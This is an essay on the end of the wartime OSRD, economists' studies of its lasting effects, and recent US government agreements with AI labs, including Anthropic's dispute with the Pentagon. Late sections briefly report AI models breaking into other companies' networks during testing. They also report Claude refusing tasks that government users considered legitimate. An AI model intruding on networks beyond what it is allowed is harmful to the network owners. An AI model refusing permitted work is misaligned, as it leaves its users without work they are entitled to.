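Bush expected the OSRD to close when the war ended, but TIME's *Yankee Scientist* reports that he wanted "something like OSRD" to continue civilian weapons research. The services also wanted to keep their scientists. In April 1944, according to the National Academies, the War and Navy Departments brought together forty senior military personnel to discuss how to do so, and Jewett offered them the help of the National Research Council. This led to a Research Board for National Security, made up of officers and civilians, under the National Academy of Sciences. Roosevelt's budget director objected to letting a private body control public money. In March 1945 the president blocked the transfer of funds the board needed, and it never became a working research agency.

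Kilgore was meanwhile drafting a bill for a National Science Foundation. In November 1944 Roosevelt wrote to Bush asking how the country could apply its wartime research experience in peacetime. Bush had suggested the request to gain an advantage over Kilgore, according to AEI's *To Reshape Federal Science Funding, Lawmakers Should Look to the Past*.

In *Science, the Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) urged caution about carrying wartime methods into peace. He wanted to remove the war's rigid controls and restore scientists' freedom of inquiry. The OSRD had aimed at particular weapons and treatments and drawn heavily on what scientists already knew. In peacetime, Bush thought, the government's main task was to pay for basic research, whose uses nobody could predict, while companies would pay for most applied research.

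Bush proposed a National Research Foundation that would support work at universities and other outside institutions but run no laboratories. One division would support long-range military research under civilian control, with money directly from Congress. The warning about wartime methods therefore did not cover the one he valued most, letting civilians develop weapons without waiting for the armed services to ask.

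### The fight over the foundation

Kilgore's rival bill of July 1945 would have given the government ownership of every invention from federally financed research, with free licences for almost anyone who applied. Irving Langmuir of General Electric told the Senate that his company did not want to hand its advantages to competitors. Bush testified that a patent the government licensed to everyone without charge had the same effect as no patent at all.

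The two sides also disagreed about who should run the foundation. According to JSTOR Daily's *Science in War, Science in Peace*, Bush wanted a committee of scientists to choose its director, while Kilgore's side wanted the president to appoint the director. Bush feared political control of science. Kilgore thought people who spent public money should answer to elected officials, and he wanted research to serve social purposes such as helping small business.

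A compromise bill passed the Senate in 1946 but not the House. In July 1947 both houses passed a version closer to Bush's plan, with a foundation run by 24 part-time members. TIME called the bill's passage the happy end of a two-year fight. Truman vetoed it in August. He would have appointed the members, but the director would have answered to them rather than to him. He objected that the bill gave private citizens control over national policy and large sums of public money. Much the same objection had stopped the Research Board for National Security.

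The National Science Foundation Act finally became law on 10 May 1950 (Jibrin and Corry, *Government Assistance to Invention and Research*, 1960). It let the president appoint the director. Its only instruction on patents was that the foundation should protect the public interest, which left the dispute between Kilgore and Bush unresolved. Bush's report had proposed $33.5 million for the foundation's first year, but Congress provided $225,000.

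### Dividing up the OSRD's work

The research had to continue during this argument, so by the time Congress created the foundation, other agencies had taken over most of the work that the government wanted to keep.

| Field | Successor | Usual method of support |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons research | Army and Navy | Contracts |
| Medical research | National Institutes of Health | Grants |
| Atomic energy | The Army from 1943, then the Atomic Energy Commission | Contracts to run government-owned laboratories and plants |
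| Basic science | National Science Foundation, from 1950 | Grants |

By the beginning of 1946, the armed services had taken over about a quarter of the programme the OSRD had been running at the end of the war, according to a budget official's memorandum that Owens cites. The Navy took two thirds of that share. In August 1946 Congress created the Office of Naval Research, which also began paying universities for basic science. Its first head was Admiral Bowen, Bush's old opponent at the Naval Research Laboratory.

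The Radiation Laboratory closed at the end of 1945, but MIT kept some of its people and equipment in a new electronics laboratory, which the armed services paid for. The OSRD took two more years to wind up. In November 1947 it still had fourteen employees, and patent matters prevented it from closing 260 contracts, about a tenth of all it had signed. A presidential order ended the agency that December.

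### Did contracts undermine civilian control?

Bush hoped that a civilian body would oversee military research after the war. In December 1945 he wrote that it would be a catastrophe if weapons research became an "uncoordinated scramble between services". Owens argues that Bush's own methods helped bring about the result he feared, because they encouraged public-private arrangements to multiply beyond any central control. Once universities had learned to work under federal contracts, any agency with money could hire them.

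The Applied Physics Laboratory fits this account well. When the Navy took over its contract in December 1944, only the customer changed, and Johns Hopkins still ran the laboratory and employed the staff. Contractors also had reasons to look for a new sponsor. In June 1945 Lee DuBridge sent Alfred Loomis a plan for the Radiation Laboratory's future. One argument for extending its work was that closing the laboratory would suddenly release 500 men under thirty, whom the Army might then draft.

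But contracts do not always lead to military control. The Atomic Energy Commission relied on universities and companies as heavily as the OSRD had, yet it remained a civilian agency because Congress had given it separate powers and its own budget. Government employment did not always keep weapons research in civilian hands either, since the Bureau of Standards gave up its fuze divisions to the Army in 1953.

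The lack of a funded civilian agency seems to have mattered more than the use of contracts. The services had large budgets in 1946, and the growing rivalry with the Soviet Union soon gave them more reason to spend on research. The proposed foundation had no budget, partly because Bush and his allies held out for a board that the president could not easily control. Owens's broader criticism of associationalism, that it relied on private elites and tried to keep politicians at a distance, explains the delay in creating the foundation better than his criticism of contracts does. Roosevelt accepted such an arrangement in the emergency of June 1940 but refused it in March 1945, and Truman refused it in 1947.

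Kilgore's plan might have left a stronger civilian agency in place when the war ended. But the armed services had opposed the plan from the start, and the agency would still have had to compete with them for money and scientists.

### The contract practices that survived

The services kept the OSRD's practice of paying for work on a problem without prescribing the method. Bush told Kilgore in a December 1945 letter that such contracts could not go out to competitive bidding, and a 1947 procurement law let the services negotiate them instead.

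Agencies also kept paying indirect costs, but the OSRD's flat rates did not last. During the war, MIT had already negotiated ceilings on its total overhead payments, while keeping the 50 per cent rate for its smaller contracts. Later agencies generally negotiated rates with each university, which took more work than applying a single percentage but matched actual costs more closely.

After the OSRD closed, federal agencies followed different patent rules. The military usually let contractors keep their patents in return for a free licence, much like the OSRD's long form, while the Atomic Energy Commission kept far more control. In the 1950s and 1960s, the National Institutes of Health generally made inventions from its research freely available to the public, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

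Medical research changed most. The National Institutes of Health kept the wartime practice of having panels of outside scientists judge proposals, but it largely replaced contracts with grants, which researchers preferred because they allowed more freedom. The National Science Foundation also chose grants, while most military research remained under contract.

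## Measured effects of the wartime contracts on later invention and industry

Kilgore feared that the OSRD's spending would give a few places a lasting advantage, while Bush predicted that federal research would make the country richer. In *America, Jump-started* (2020), the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat tested both ideas using OSRD contract and patent records they compiled from the National Archives, and found support for each. Places that did more OSRD research patented more for decades afterwards, and the gains appeared only in counties that were already among the most inventive. The results do not show whether contracts worked better than government laboratories would have.

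### How they compared places

Gross and Sampat matched the OSRD's patents to all U.S. patents granted from 1920 to 1979. They counted patents instead of dollars partly because patents indicate more accurately where the work took place, while a contract might list only a company's headquarters.

They then divided the country into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county, and calculated each cluster's OSRD share, the percentage of its patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that came from OSRD research.

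| County | Field | OSRD patents | OSRD share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlesex, Massachusetts (MIT and Harvard) | Communications | 216 | 45.5% |
| Middlesex, Massachusetts | All fields | 446 | 12.3% |
| Alameda, California (Berkeley) | Nuclear and X-rays | 56 | 68.3% |
| Cook, Illinois (Chicago) | All fields | 121 | 0.7% |

Cook County, which includes Chicago, produced more than a hundred OSRD patents, but these were a small share of the county's total. In Middlesex County, nearly half of all communications patents came from the OSRD.

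The main equation covers every year from 1930 to 1970. In simplified form it is:

log(patents) = effect for that year × log(OSRD share) + cluster constant + year constant

The cluster constant removes permanent differences, such as Boston's long lead over a farming county, and the year constant removes changes that affect every cluster, such as a recession. The remaining variation shows whether and when clusters with a high OSRD share pulled away from the others. This version leaves out clusters without OSRD patents because zero has no logarithm, so Gross and Sampat also sorted clusters into four groups by OSRD share and compared each group with the clusters that had no OSRD patents.

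### The effect on patenting

Before 1940, clusters with high and low OSRD shares grew at about the same rate. The high-share clusters surged during the war, fell back when it ended, and then pulled steadily ahead until at least 1970. Gross and Sampat estimate that doubling a cluster's OSRD share was associated with 20 per cent more patents by 1960 and 30 per cent more by 1970.

These percentages appear to come directly from the equation's coefficients, a common shortcut that is accurate only for small changes. If the 1970 coefficient is 0.3, doubling the share multiplies patents by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. If two clusters each filed 100 patents in 1930 and one had twice the other's share, they would differ by 23 per cent in 1970, not 30. The reported gap between the most heavily funded clusters and those with no OSRD patents is 40 to 60 per cent.

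In Middlesex County, an extreme case, communications patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war, fell back to roughly their pre-war number, and by 1965 had reached more than ten times that number. But the overall result does not depend on Middlesex, since it held when Gross and Sampat left out leading states such as Massachusetts and California.

The effect was strongest in electrical and electronic technology, where it reached 40 per cent by 1970. Related fields in the same county also gained, though less. Clusters with low OSRD shares lost ground after the war, so some of the growth in other clusters may have been invention that moved there rather than additional invention.

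### Whether these places would have grown anyway

The OSRD looked for the most capable contractors, and the places where they worked might have prospered without it. Gross and Sampat respond mainly that high-share clusters were not already pulling ahead in the 1930s. They also argue that the agency chose projects for their use in the war, not their commercial future. Bush put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets, for example, because he expected such rockets to matter only in later wars. MIT got the radar laboratory even though Boston was not then a centre of the electronics industry.

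This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that the money went to places that were already growing. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that a post-war electronics boom would have favoured places with strong physics departments anyway, because those places had little chance to show that advantage in the 1930s. When Gross and Sampat split the counties by pre-war patenting, the whole effect came from the top 5 per cent.

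The year constant is also the same for every field. If electronics grew quickly everywhere after 1945, clusters that specialised in it would grow faster than those making furniture, and the estimated effect of the OSRD could include that difference. The 40 per cent estimate comes from comparing electronics clusters only with one another, which removes much of this problem.

Gross and Sampat also compared American patenting with patenting in Britain and France. In the quarter of patent classes with the most OSRD work, American patenting had grown over 50 per cent more than foreign patenting by 1970. The two had followed similar trends before the war. A worldwide boom in electronics would not explain that gap. But Britain and France suffered far more war damage, and if it held back their electronics industries more than their other industries, the comparison would overstate the OSRD's effect.

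### Why the effect lasted

Most of the later growth came from patents that did not cite OSRD patents and from companies that had not been OSRD contractors. Inventions that built on wartime inventions, and contractors that kept their lead, therefore account for little of it.

Continued government funding is a more serious possibility, since the Cold War brought large military research budgets to many of the same places. Government-funded patents increased in high-share clusters, but other patents increased at a similar rate. The OSRD's effect was also about the same whether a cluster received much or little government research money after the war.

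Gross and Sampat conclude that the cause was agglomeration, the advantage companies gain from being near others in the same field. They can share suppliers, hire from the same pool of engineers and learn from one another's work. Several changes fit this explanation. Local companies patented more, companies from other fields and other counties moved in, and new ones started. The largest patent holder's share of a typical cluster fell, and inventors increasingly cited patents from their own cluster.

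But their test of government support measures research that led to government-funded patents, not military purchases, so it could miss a company that sold radar to the Air Force for years without filing such a patent. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *Crisis Innovation*, describe separate work with Maria Roche of Harvard Business School on how the Radiation Laboratory helped create new industries. They credit the laboratory with leaving behind technical knowledge, trained people and manufacturing skill, but also stress that the military remained an "anchor customer". Agglomeration may have kept these clusters growing partly because the government kept buying from them.

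### What patents miss

A simple patent count gives a minor circuit the same weight as the cavity magnetron. Gross and Sampat got similar results when they gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often, which partly eases this concern. But no patent count includes unpatented manufacturing methods, or the skills of an engineer who learned to make microwave equipment at MIT and then joined a company.

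Wartime secrecy orders, which also delayed the patents themselves, further distort the record. Gross and Sampat report that at the height of the war the orders covered more than half of patents in some sensitive fields, and as many as 90 per cent in some of these. In a separate study, Gross found that affected companies without government business moved away from patenting in those fields. The orders also kept inventions off the market and slowed work that might have built on them. The wartime programme therefore hindered later invention in some ways as well as helping it, and comparing OSRD shares does not isolate these effects.

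### Jobs and new companies

To see whether invention led to jobs, Gross and Sampat looked at electrical and electronic manufacturing in 1980. They report that employment in an industry was roughly 90 per cent higher in counties with related OSRD patents than in counties without them. That figure understates the difference because it reads a logarithmic coefficient of 0.9 as a percentage. The coefficient means that employment was about two and a half times as high.

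The employment figures cover only 1980, so they cannot show whether those counties were already ahead in 1940. Many of the industries barely existed then, which makes a large earlier lead less likely. Company founding dates go back further. The gap in new electrical and electronic companies between counties with and without OSRD work widened in every decade from the 1940s to the 1970s. However, a small gap already existed in the 1930s, and the records include only companies that survived until 1980.

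Neither comparison can show whether the contracts created new jobs and companies or drew them from other counties. This hardly matters for Kilgore's argument, because either would widen the gap between regions. Sampat said on the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast* that large research programmes tied to particular places can worsen regional inequality even when they promote innovation. He and Gross think Kilgore was right to worry about concentration, but they do not claim that spreading the money more widely would have served the war effort equally well, because they have no comparison that could show it.

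### Medical research and the drug industry

In their 2025 study of the Committee on Medical Research, Gross and Sampat compared scientific subjects instead of places. They used National Library of Medicine software to sort the committee's contracts and 5.5 million scientific publications from 1930 to 1970 by subject, then compared subjects that had at least one wartime contract with those that had none.

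The evidence for a lasting effect is much stronger for subjects with few pre-war publications than for well-established ones. Among the less-studied subjects, those the committee supported had grown little more than the others before 1940. According to NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* (2025), the increase in their output relative to 1930 peaked at nearly 100 per cent by the early 1950s and was still about 60 per cent in 1970. Well-established subjects were already growing before the war, grew faster during it, then declined to about their 1940 level by 1970.

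The pattern varied by subject. Annual publications on penicillin rose from zero before the war to 450 at their wartime peak, then settled at around 150. Research on malaria drugs also rose sharply during the war but did not stay high.

Gross and Sampat tested whether war itself might direct scientists towards military medicine, even without a research agency. They looked at the medical problems of the First World War, when the government had no comparable programme, and found little sign of similar growth. This makes wartime demand a less likely explanation, although the comparison is imperfect because medical science had changed a great deal by 1941. Allowing for later funding from the National Institutes of Health did not change their main results.

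Among the less developed subjects, the committee's support raised publications in basic science by 40 to 50 per cent and in clinical medicine by 25 to 30 per cent. The exact figures depend on how one classifies journals. A programme aimed at urgent military problems evidently led to a good deal of basic research. Bush had argued in *Science, the Endless Frontier* that basic research sets the pace for technology, but in wartime medicine practical problems also raised new scientific questions.

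The study also covers 1,010 drugs that companies introduced in the United States between 1940 and 1975. In the 1950s, drug categories the committee had supported produced one or two more new drugs a year than other categories. At the peak, companies that had taken part in the wartime work introduced about one more drug a year than other drug companies. Antibiotics alone do not explain either result. Pfizer, for example, had no experience developing drugs before it became the Army's largest penicillin supplier. It then developed other antibiotics and later moved into other kinds of drugs.

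The list of drugs begins in 1940, so it cannot show whether these companies were already more inventive before the war. Patent records go back further and show no shift towards science among the participating companies before the war. After the war, those companies' drug patents cited scientific papers much more often. By the early 1950s, coverage of the committee's subjects in *Cecil Textbook of Medicine*, a standard work for doctors, had also grown 20 to 30 per cent more than coverage of other subjects.

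### The research programme and the contract

These studies compare places, subjects and companies that had more wartime research with those that had less. None compares research contracts with a state takeover of the same laboratories, or with government laboratories doing the same work. The data therefore cannot show whether Middlesex County would have produced just as many patents in 1965 if the Army had taken over MIT's radar laboratory in 1941 and kept the same scientists there. The county might have produced fewer if scientists had refused to join or companies had learned less from them.

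The studies also count different arrangements together as OSRD research. Gross and Sampat include 388 patents associated with the Manhattan Project, about one in eight of the 3,137 they use. The medical study includes some drug companies that made penicillin under agreements with the War Production Board, and the medical committee paid nothing under many of its contracts with companies. The estimates therefore reflect coordination, military demand and access to materials as well as research funding.

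For most contracts, Gross and Sampat's records show which patent clause applied, but they do not compare the two clauses in their main results. A comparison would be difficult because companies and central laboratories usually had different clauses, so any difference in later patenting could come from the type of institution rather than the clause.

The studies provide even less evidence about how much the OSRD helped to win the war. That judgement still rests mainly on histories by insiders such as Stewart and Baxter, with trial results and production figures as a partial check. Neither these sources nor the patent record after 1945 can show how the war would have gone without the agency.

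### Where Gross and Sampat think the model applies

In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat compare the OSRD and the Manhattan Project with two modern problems for which politicians and scientists have called for a wartime effort.

| | Problem | Users of the results | Direction of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One weapon | The US government | Central |
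| OSRD | Dozens of military and medical problems | The American armed services and Allied governments | Central priorities, with research spread among contractors |
| Climate research | Many technologies for different needs | Companies and people around the world | Many governments and organisations, with no common means of setting priorities |
| COVID-19 | Vaccines, treatments, tests and ways to limit spread | Hospitals, schools, businesses and the public | In the United States, a central vaccine programme but no single agency for the rest |

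Gross and Sampat agree with an earlier argument by David Mowery, Richard Nelson and Ben Martin that the Manhattan Project is a poor guide for climate policy. The project had one goal and one customer, which could use the bomb without persuading anyone to buy it. The OSRD is a somewhat closer model, because it managed many projects for many users and sometimes had to change how those users worked. But cutting emissions also requires persuading private owners, in countries with conflicting interests, to replace equipment that still works. Gross and Sampat doubt that an agency like the OSRD could do this.

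Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat think the OSRD model is better suited to sudden emergencies, when losses grow quickly and several problems need research at once, than to normal times. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (2021) argues that such emergencies may need different policies because speed matters so much. An agency might pay for several approaches at once, or build factories before trials are complete, even though some of the money will be wasted.

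Operation Warp Speed, the successful American vaccine programme, did both, and its planners modelled it on the Manhattan Project. Gross and Sampat argue that the wider pandemic response would have benefited from one agency that also looked for gaps in research on treatments, testing and the effects of closing schools. The National Institutes of Health was slow to redirect its funding, partly because it usually waits for scientists to propose projects. Gross and Sampat suggest setting up emergency grant procedures in advance, or a special agency for the government to activate in a crisis.

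This is an argument from analogy, which their measurements of patents and publications do not test. They also give reasons for caution. In 1940 Bush could survey most of the country's research capacity in one summer, but the United States now has nearly 300 active research universities and thousands of companies that do research. A single agency would find it harder to keep track of all their work. Existing agencies also already use many of the OSRD's methods, and political divisions would have made a central programme harder to run in 2020. The OSRD's main customers could order people to use its results, as General MacArthur did with atabrine, whereas no American agency had that kind of authority over most of the people who needed a COVID-19 vaccine.

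## Government contracts and agreements with AI labs

The OSRD started paying for microwave radar and proximity fuzes before anyone had a working device. AI labs, by contrast, had already built capable models with private money when the US government became a customer. The government mostly buys access to these models or help adapting them. It also pays for research on problems it has chosen, but most of that money goes to projects that use AI in other sciences. Other agreements involve no purchase, and in one of them the companies promise to audit themselves.

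### The Pentagon's 2025 agreements

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years and covered integrating AI across the department, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

The Pentagon's award to OpenAI that June had a ceiling of $200 million, but the Pentagon committed only about $2 million at the start. The award was for prototypes of AI tools for combat and administration. It used a type of agreement that is exempt from most procurement rules and lets the two sides negotiate who owns the results. The agreement is close in form to an OSRD contract, since in both the government names a problem and pays an outside organization to work on it.

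The Pentagon also paid for advice. The AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the industry, quotes contracts under which AI companies would provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". The companies were to predict the dangers of future models so that the Pentagon would not be surprised by them. This may be the closest the agreements come to wartime contract research, because the government was paying for expert judgement on a question it could not answer alone.

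Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist, sees a conflict of interest in letting companies assess the risks of their own products and would prefer that the government rely on independent assessments. She pointed to recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. The Pentagon could pay for a lab's forecasts and test them itself, as the Navy tested the proximity fuze before ordering it in quantity. But a forecast about a model that does not yet exist is much harder to check than a fuze.

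### Buying access to finished models

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of Claude models made for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

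These were purchases of an existing product. Anthropic supplied a trained model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested it before approving it for use. Once it was approved, Anthropic could not see what users asked, change the model or shut it down. To improve the model, the company had to train a new one, which went through the same tests.

When an agency buys commercial software, it normally gets much the same licence as other customers, and the seller keeps ownership. Claude's licence came with a usage policy that banned some applications. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon some uses that it denied ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and attack it without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical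 means of enforcing these limits.

The Pentagon had given more thought to ownership. In August 2025 it published a guide to help its contracting officers acquire intellectual property rights in military AI systems. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* notes that the department was in dispute with Anthropic within five months, and argues that the department's strategy for acquiring those rights was conflicted. But the dispute was over what a customer could do with Claude, not who owned it.

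### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, the government's main programme for using AI in scientific research. The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as bringing together 15 federal agencies, companies, universities and the Energy Department's national laboratories. The order required the department to list at least 20 scientific and technological challenges of national importance, so the state chooses the problems, as Vannevar Bush's committees did.

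*White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that by July 2026 agencies had committed more than $5 billion and selected 278 projects from over 5,000 applications. Fewer than 6 per cent of applications succeeded, and the average award is about $18 million if all the money goes to these projects. The OSRD's $536 million would be very roughly $10 billion at 2026 prices, so the two programmes are of comparable size. The selection method most resembles that of the OSRD's medical programme, where researchers also proposed the projects.

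AI labs have a supporting role. In December 2025 the Energy Department announced collaboration agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose models researchers can use. In a government project that uses Claude to search for a new battery material, for example, the research is on batteries and Anthropic provides a tool.

The order told the department to write policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets, including for discoveries from experiments directed by AI, but did not decide who would own the results. The labs have less at stake here than the companies that refused the NDRC's first patent clause, because a discovery such as a new battery material would not compete with their models.

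On the day he announced the $5 billion, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, released a report urging the government to shift research money from universities towards individual scientists and systems suited to AI. At the OSRD, Vannevar Bush had instead contracted with institutions.

### Testing new models before release

On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced voluntary agreements with several leading labs that let it examine their models before release. An executive order then made such reviews a formal option, according to the accounting firm EY. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the reviews have covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The government gets information about a product that the company has designed and paid for, but it doesn't buy anything. The company can decline to take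 part.

In August the White House discussed a framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies, but would not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes complaints from smaller labs and critics who feared that the government was giving those companies a head start. Senator Kilgore made much the same complaint about the few large contractors that dominated the OSRD's work. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to put oversight of advanced AI under civilian leadership, said it belonged in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

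### The order and accord of 29 September 2026

On 29 September Trump signed an executive order to replace the government's term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The same day, he and six AI companies signed an accord on how the companies would manage the technology's risks.

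The companies that signed the safety accord agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The audits include independent ones, and the companies also promised protections against AI systems gaining unauthorized access to computers (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

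Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* reports that the accord creates no legally binding rules, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. A company that broke an OSRD contract could lose its payments, but the accord offers no payments that could be withheld from a company that ignores it.

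Officials think the promises could still have legal consequences. Scott Kupor, co-chair of the president's task force, told Curi that outside audits and direct reports to company boards have serious implications under securities law. A company that misled investors about an audit could face a lawsuit. But securities law would not require it to hire an auditor, or stop it from releasing a dangerous model whose risks it had honestly disclosed. The task force has 120 days to finish its work, which takes it into early 2027.

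### Anthropic's two restrictions

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, began discussing the use of Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing the Pentagon and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a clause permitting any lawful use.

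Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. His main argument for the surveillance limit was that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to prevent, so a contract permitting "all lawful uses" would give Americans little protection. Better models might remove the first objection, but the second would remain until Congress changed the law.

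The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call the company for permission when it needed an exception. The Pentagon objected that an officer in the middle of an operation could not wait for a company to decide. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

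At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions. This second threat implied that the government needed Claude, which conflicted with treating it as too dangerous to use.

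Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

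Anthropic stood to earn at most $100 million a year from its 2025 agreement, but it told the court that the full set of penalties could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, mostly because other companies would stop buying from it.

The government did not consistently act as though Anthropic were a threat. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on contract language. In April Anthropic gave agencies access to Mythos, a new model for finding security flaws in software, and put resources into securing critical systems at no cost to national security customers. News outlets reported that month that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos.

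### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the two laws have different rules for appeals. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. In Washington, a three-judge panel refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it 2–1 on 25 September.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
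|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic, and a designation under a 2010 law | A designation under a 2018 law |
| Who can pose a supply-chain risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was there a real risk? | No | Yes |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
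| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found little evidence for the claim of risk. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, which Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the result. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war, but the company could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Government lawyers later dropped that argument and said instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Judge Lin also found no sign that the Pentagon had considered milder measures, which the law required it to do. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

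The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) started from the fact that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that these restrictions had stopped government users more than once, and that the dispute over the military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The incident the government stressed in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, so the incident is weak evidence about Claude Gov, but it shows that a model can refuse work its government user thinks legitimate.

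The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement, because an American company with a policy dispute fits more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary". The scope of the measures explains more. The 2018 law covers the Pentagon's own contracts and subcontracts, and a buyer has an obvious reason to turn away a supplier that will not accept its terms. That reason does not justify forbidding an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude in its payroll department, which is the kind of ban Lin struck down. On free speech, however, the courts read the same events in opposite ways. Trump and Hegseth had attacked both Anthropic's politics and its refusal to sign, so their statements give some support to each reading.

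Supporters of each side have criticised the ruling that went against it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors unsure where they stand.

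On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse bases this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, too few to support a firm prediction. The September ruling stands until the court acts.

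### How the terms compare with the OSRD's

| Arrangement | What the government gets | Who pays | Who sets the terms of use | Who keeps the intellectual property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSRD research contract | Research on a problem it has chosen | The government, at cost | The government, for military uses | The contractor under the long form; the government decides under the short form |
| Pentagon agreements of 2025 | Prototypes, help in adapting models, and risk forecasts | The government, up to $200 million a company | The Pentagon now demands all lawful uses | The company keeps its models; rights in new work are negotiable |
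| Access to existing models | Use of a finished product | The agency or its contractor | The company's usage policy, unless the contract overrides it | The company |
| Genesis Mission | Research on scientific problems it has chosen | Federal agencies | The agencies and their partners | Depends on Energy Department policy |
| Testing before release | Information about a new model | No purchase | A voluntary agreement | The company |
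| September accord | Promises of controls and audits | No purchase | The companies | Not affected |

Both sides of the Anthropic dispute could find support in the wartime contracts. An AI lab that paid for its own model has at least as strong a claim to own it as the companies that won the long-form clause had to own their inventions. But that clause also gave the government a free licence for every military use. The companies did not ask to decide which weapons the Navy could put their tubes in.

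A restriction on military use is therefore a larger demand than the ones Bush accepted, and it concerns a different kind of product. A radio company could test a tube and state what shocks it would withstand, whereas Anthropic was selling a general-purpose system that the Pentagon could use for tasks the company had never tested. A supplier of such a system has good grounds for saying where it is unreliable. This argument supports Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons better than its limit on surveillance, which rested mainly on a judgement about what the law should forbid.

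The government also had more bargaining power in 2026 than during the war. The NDRC had to give way when companies refused its terms, but Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Competition between labs with similar products makes each one easier to replace, at least for a buyer who wants a finished model. That competition would help the government less if it wanted research that only one lab's staff knew how to do.

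## What the wartime model implies for mobilizing AI labs

Under the government's agreements with AI labs, the companies remain privately owned and mostly decide what to build. Many people think this arrangement cannot or should not last. Their proposals range from a national crash programme to public ownership of half the companies' shares. Those who look to the Second World War for a model usually choose the Manhattan Project.

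### Proposals for more state control

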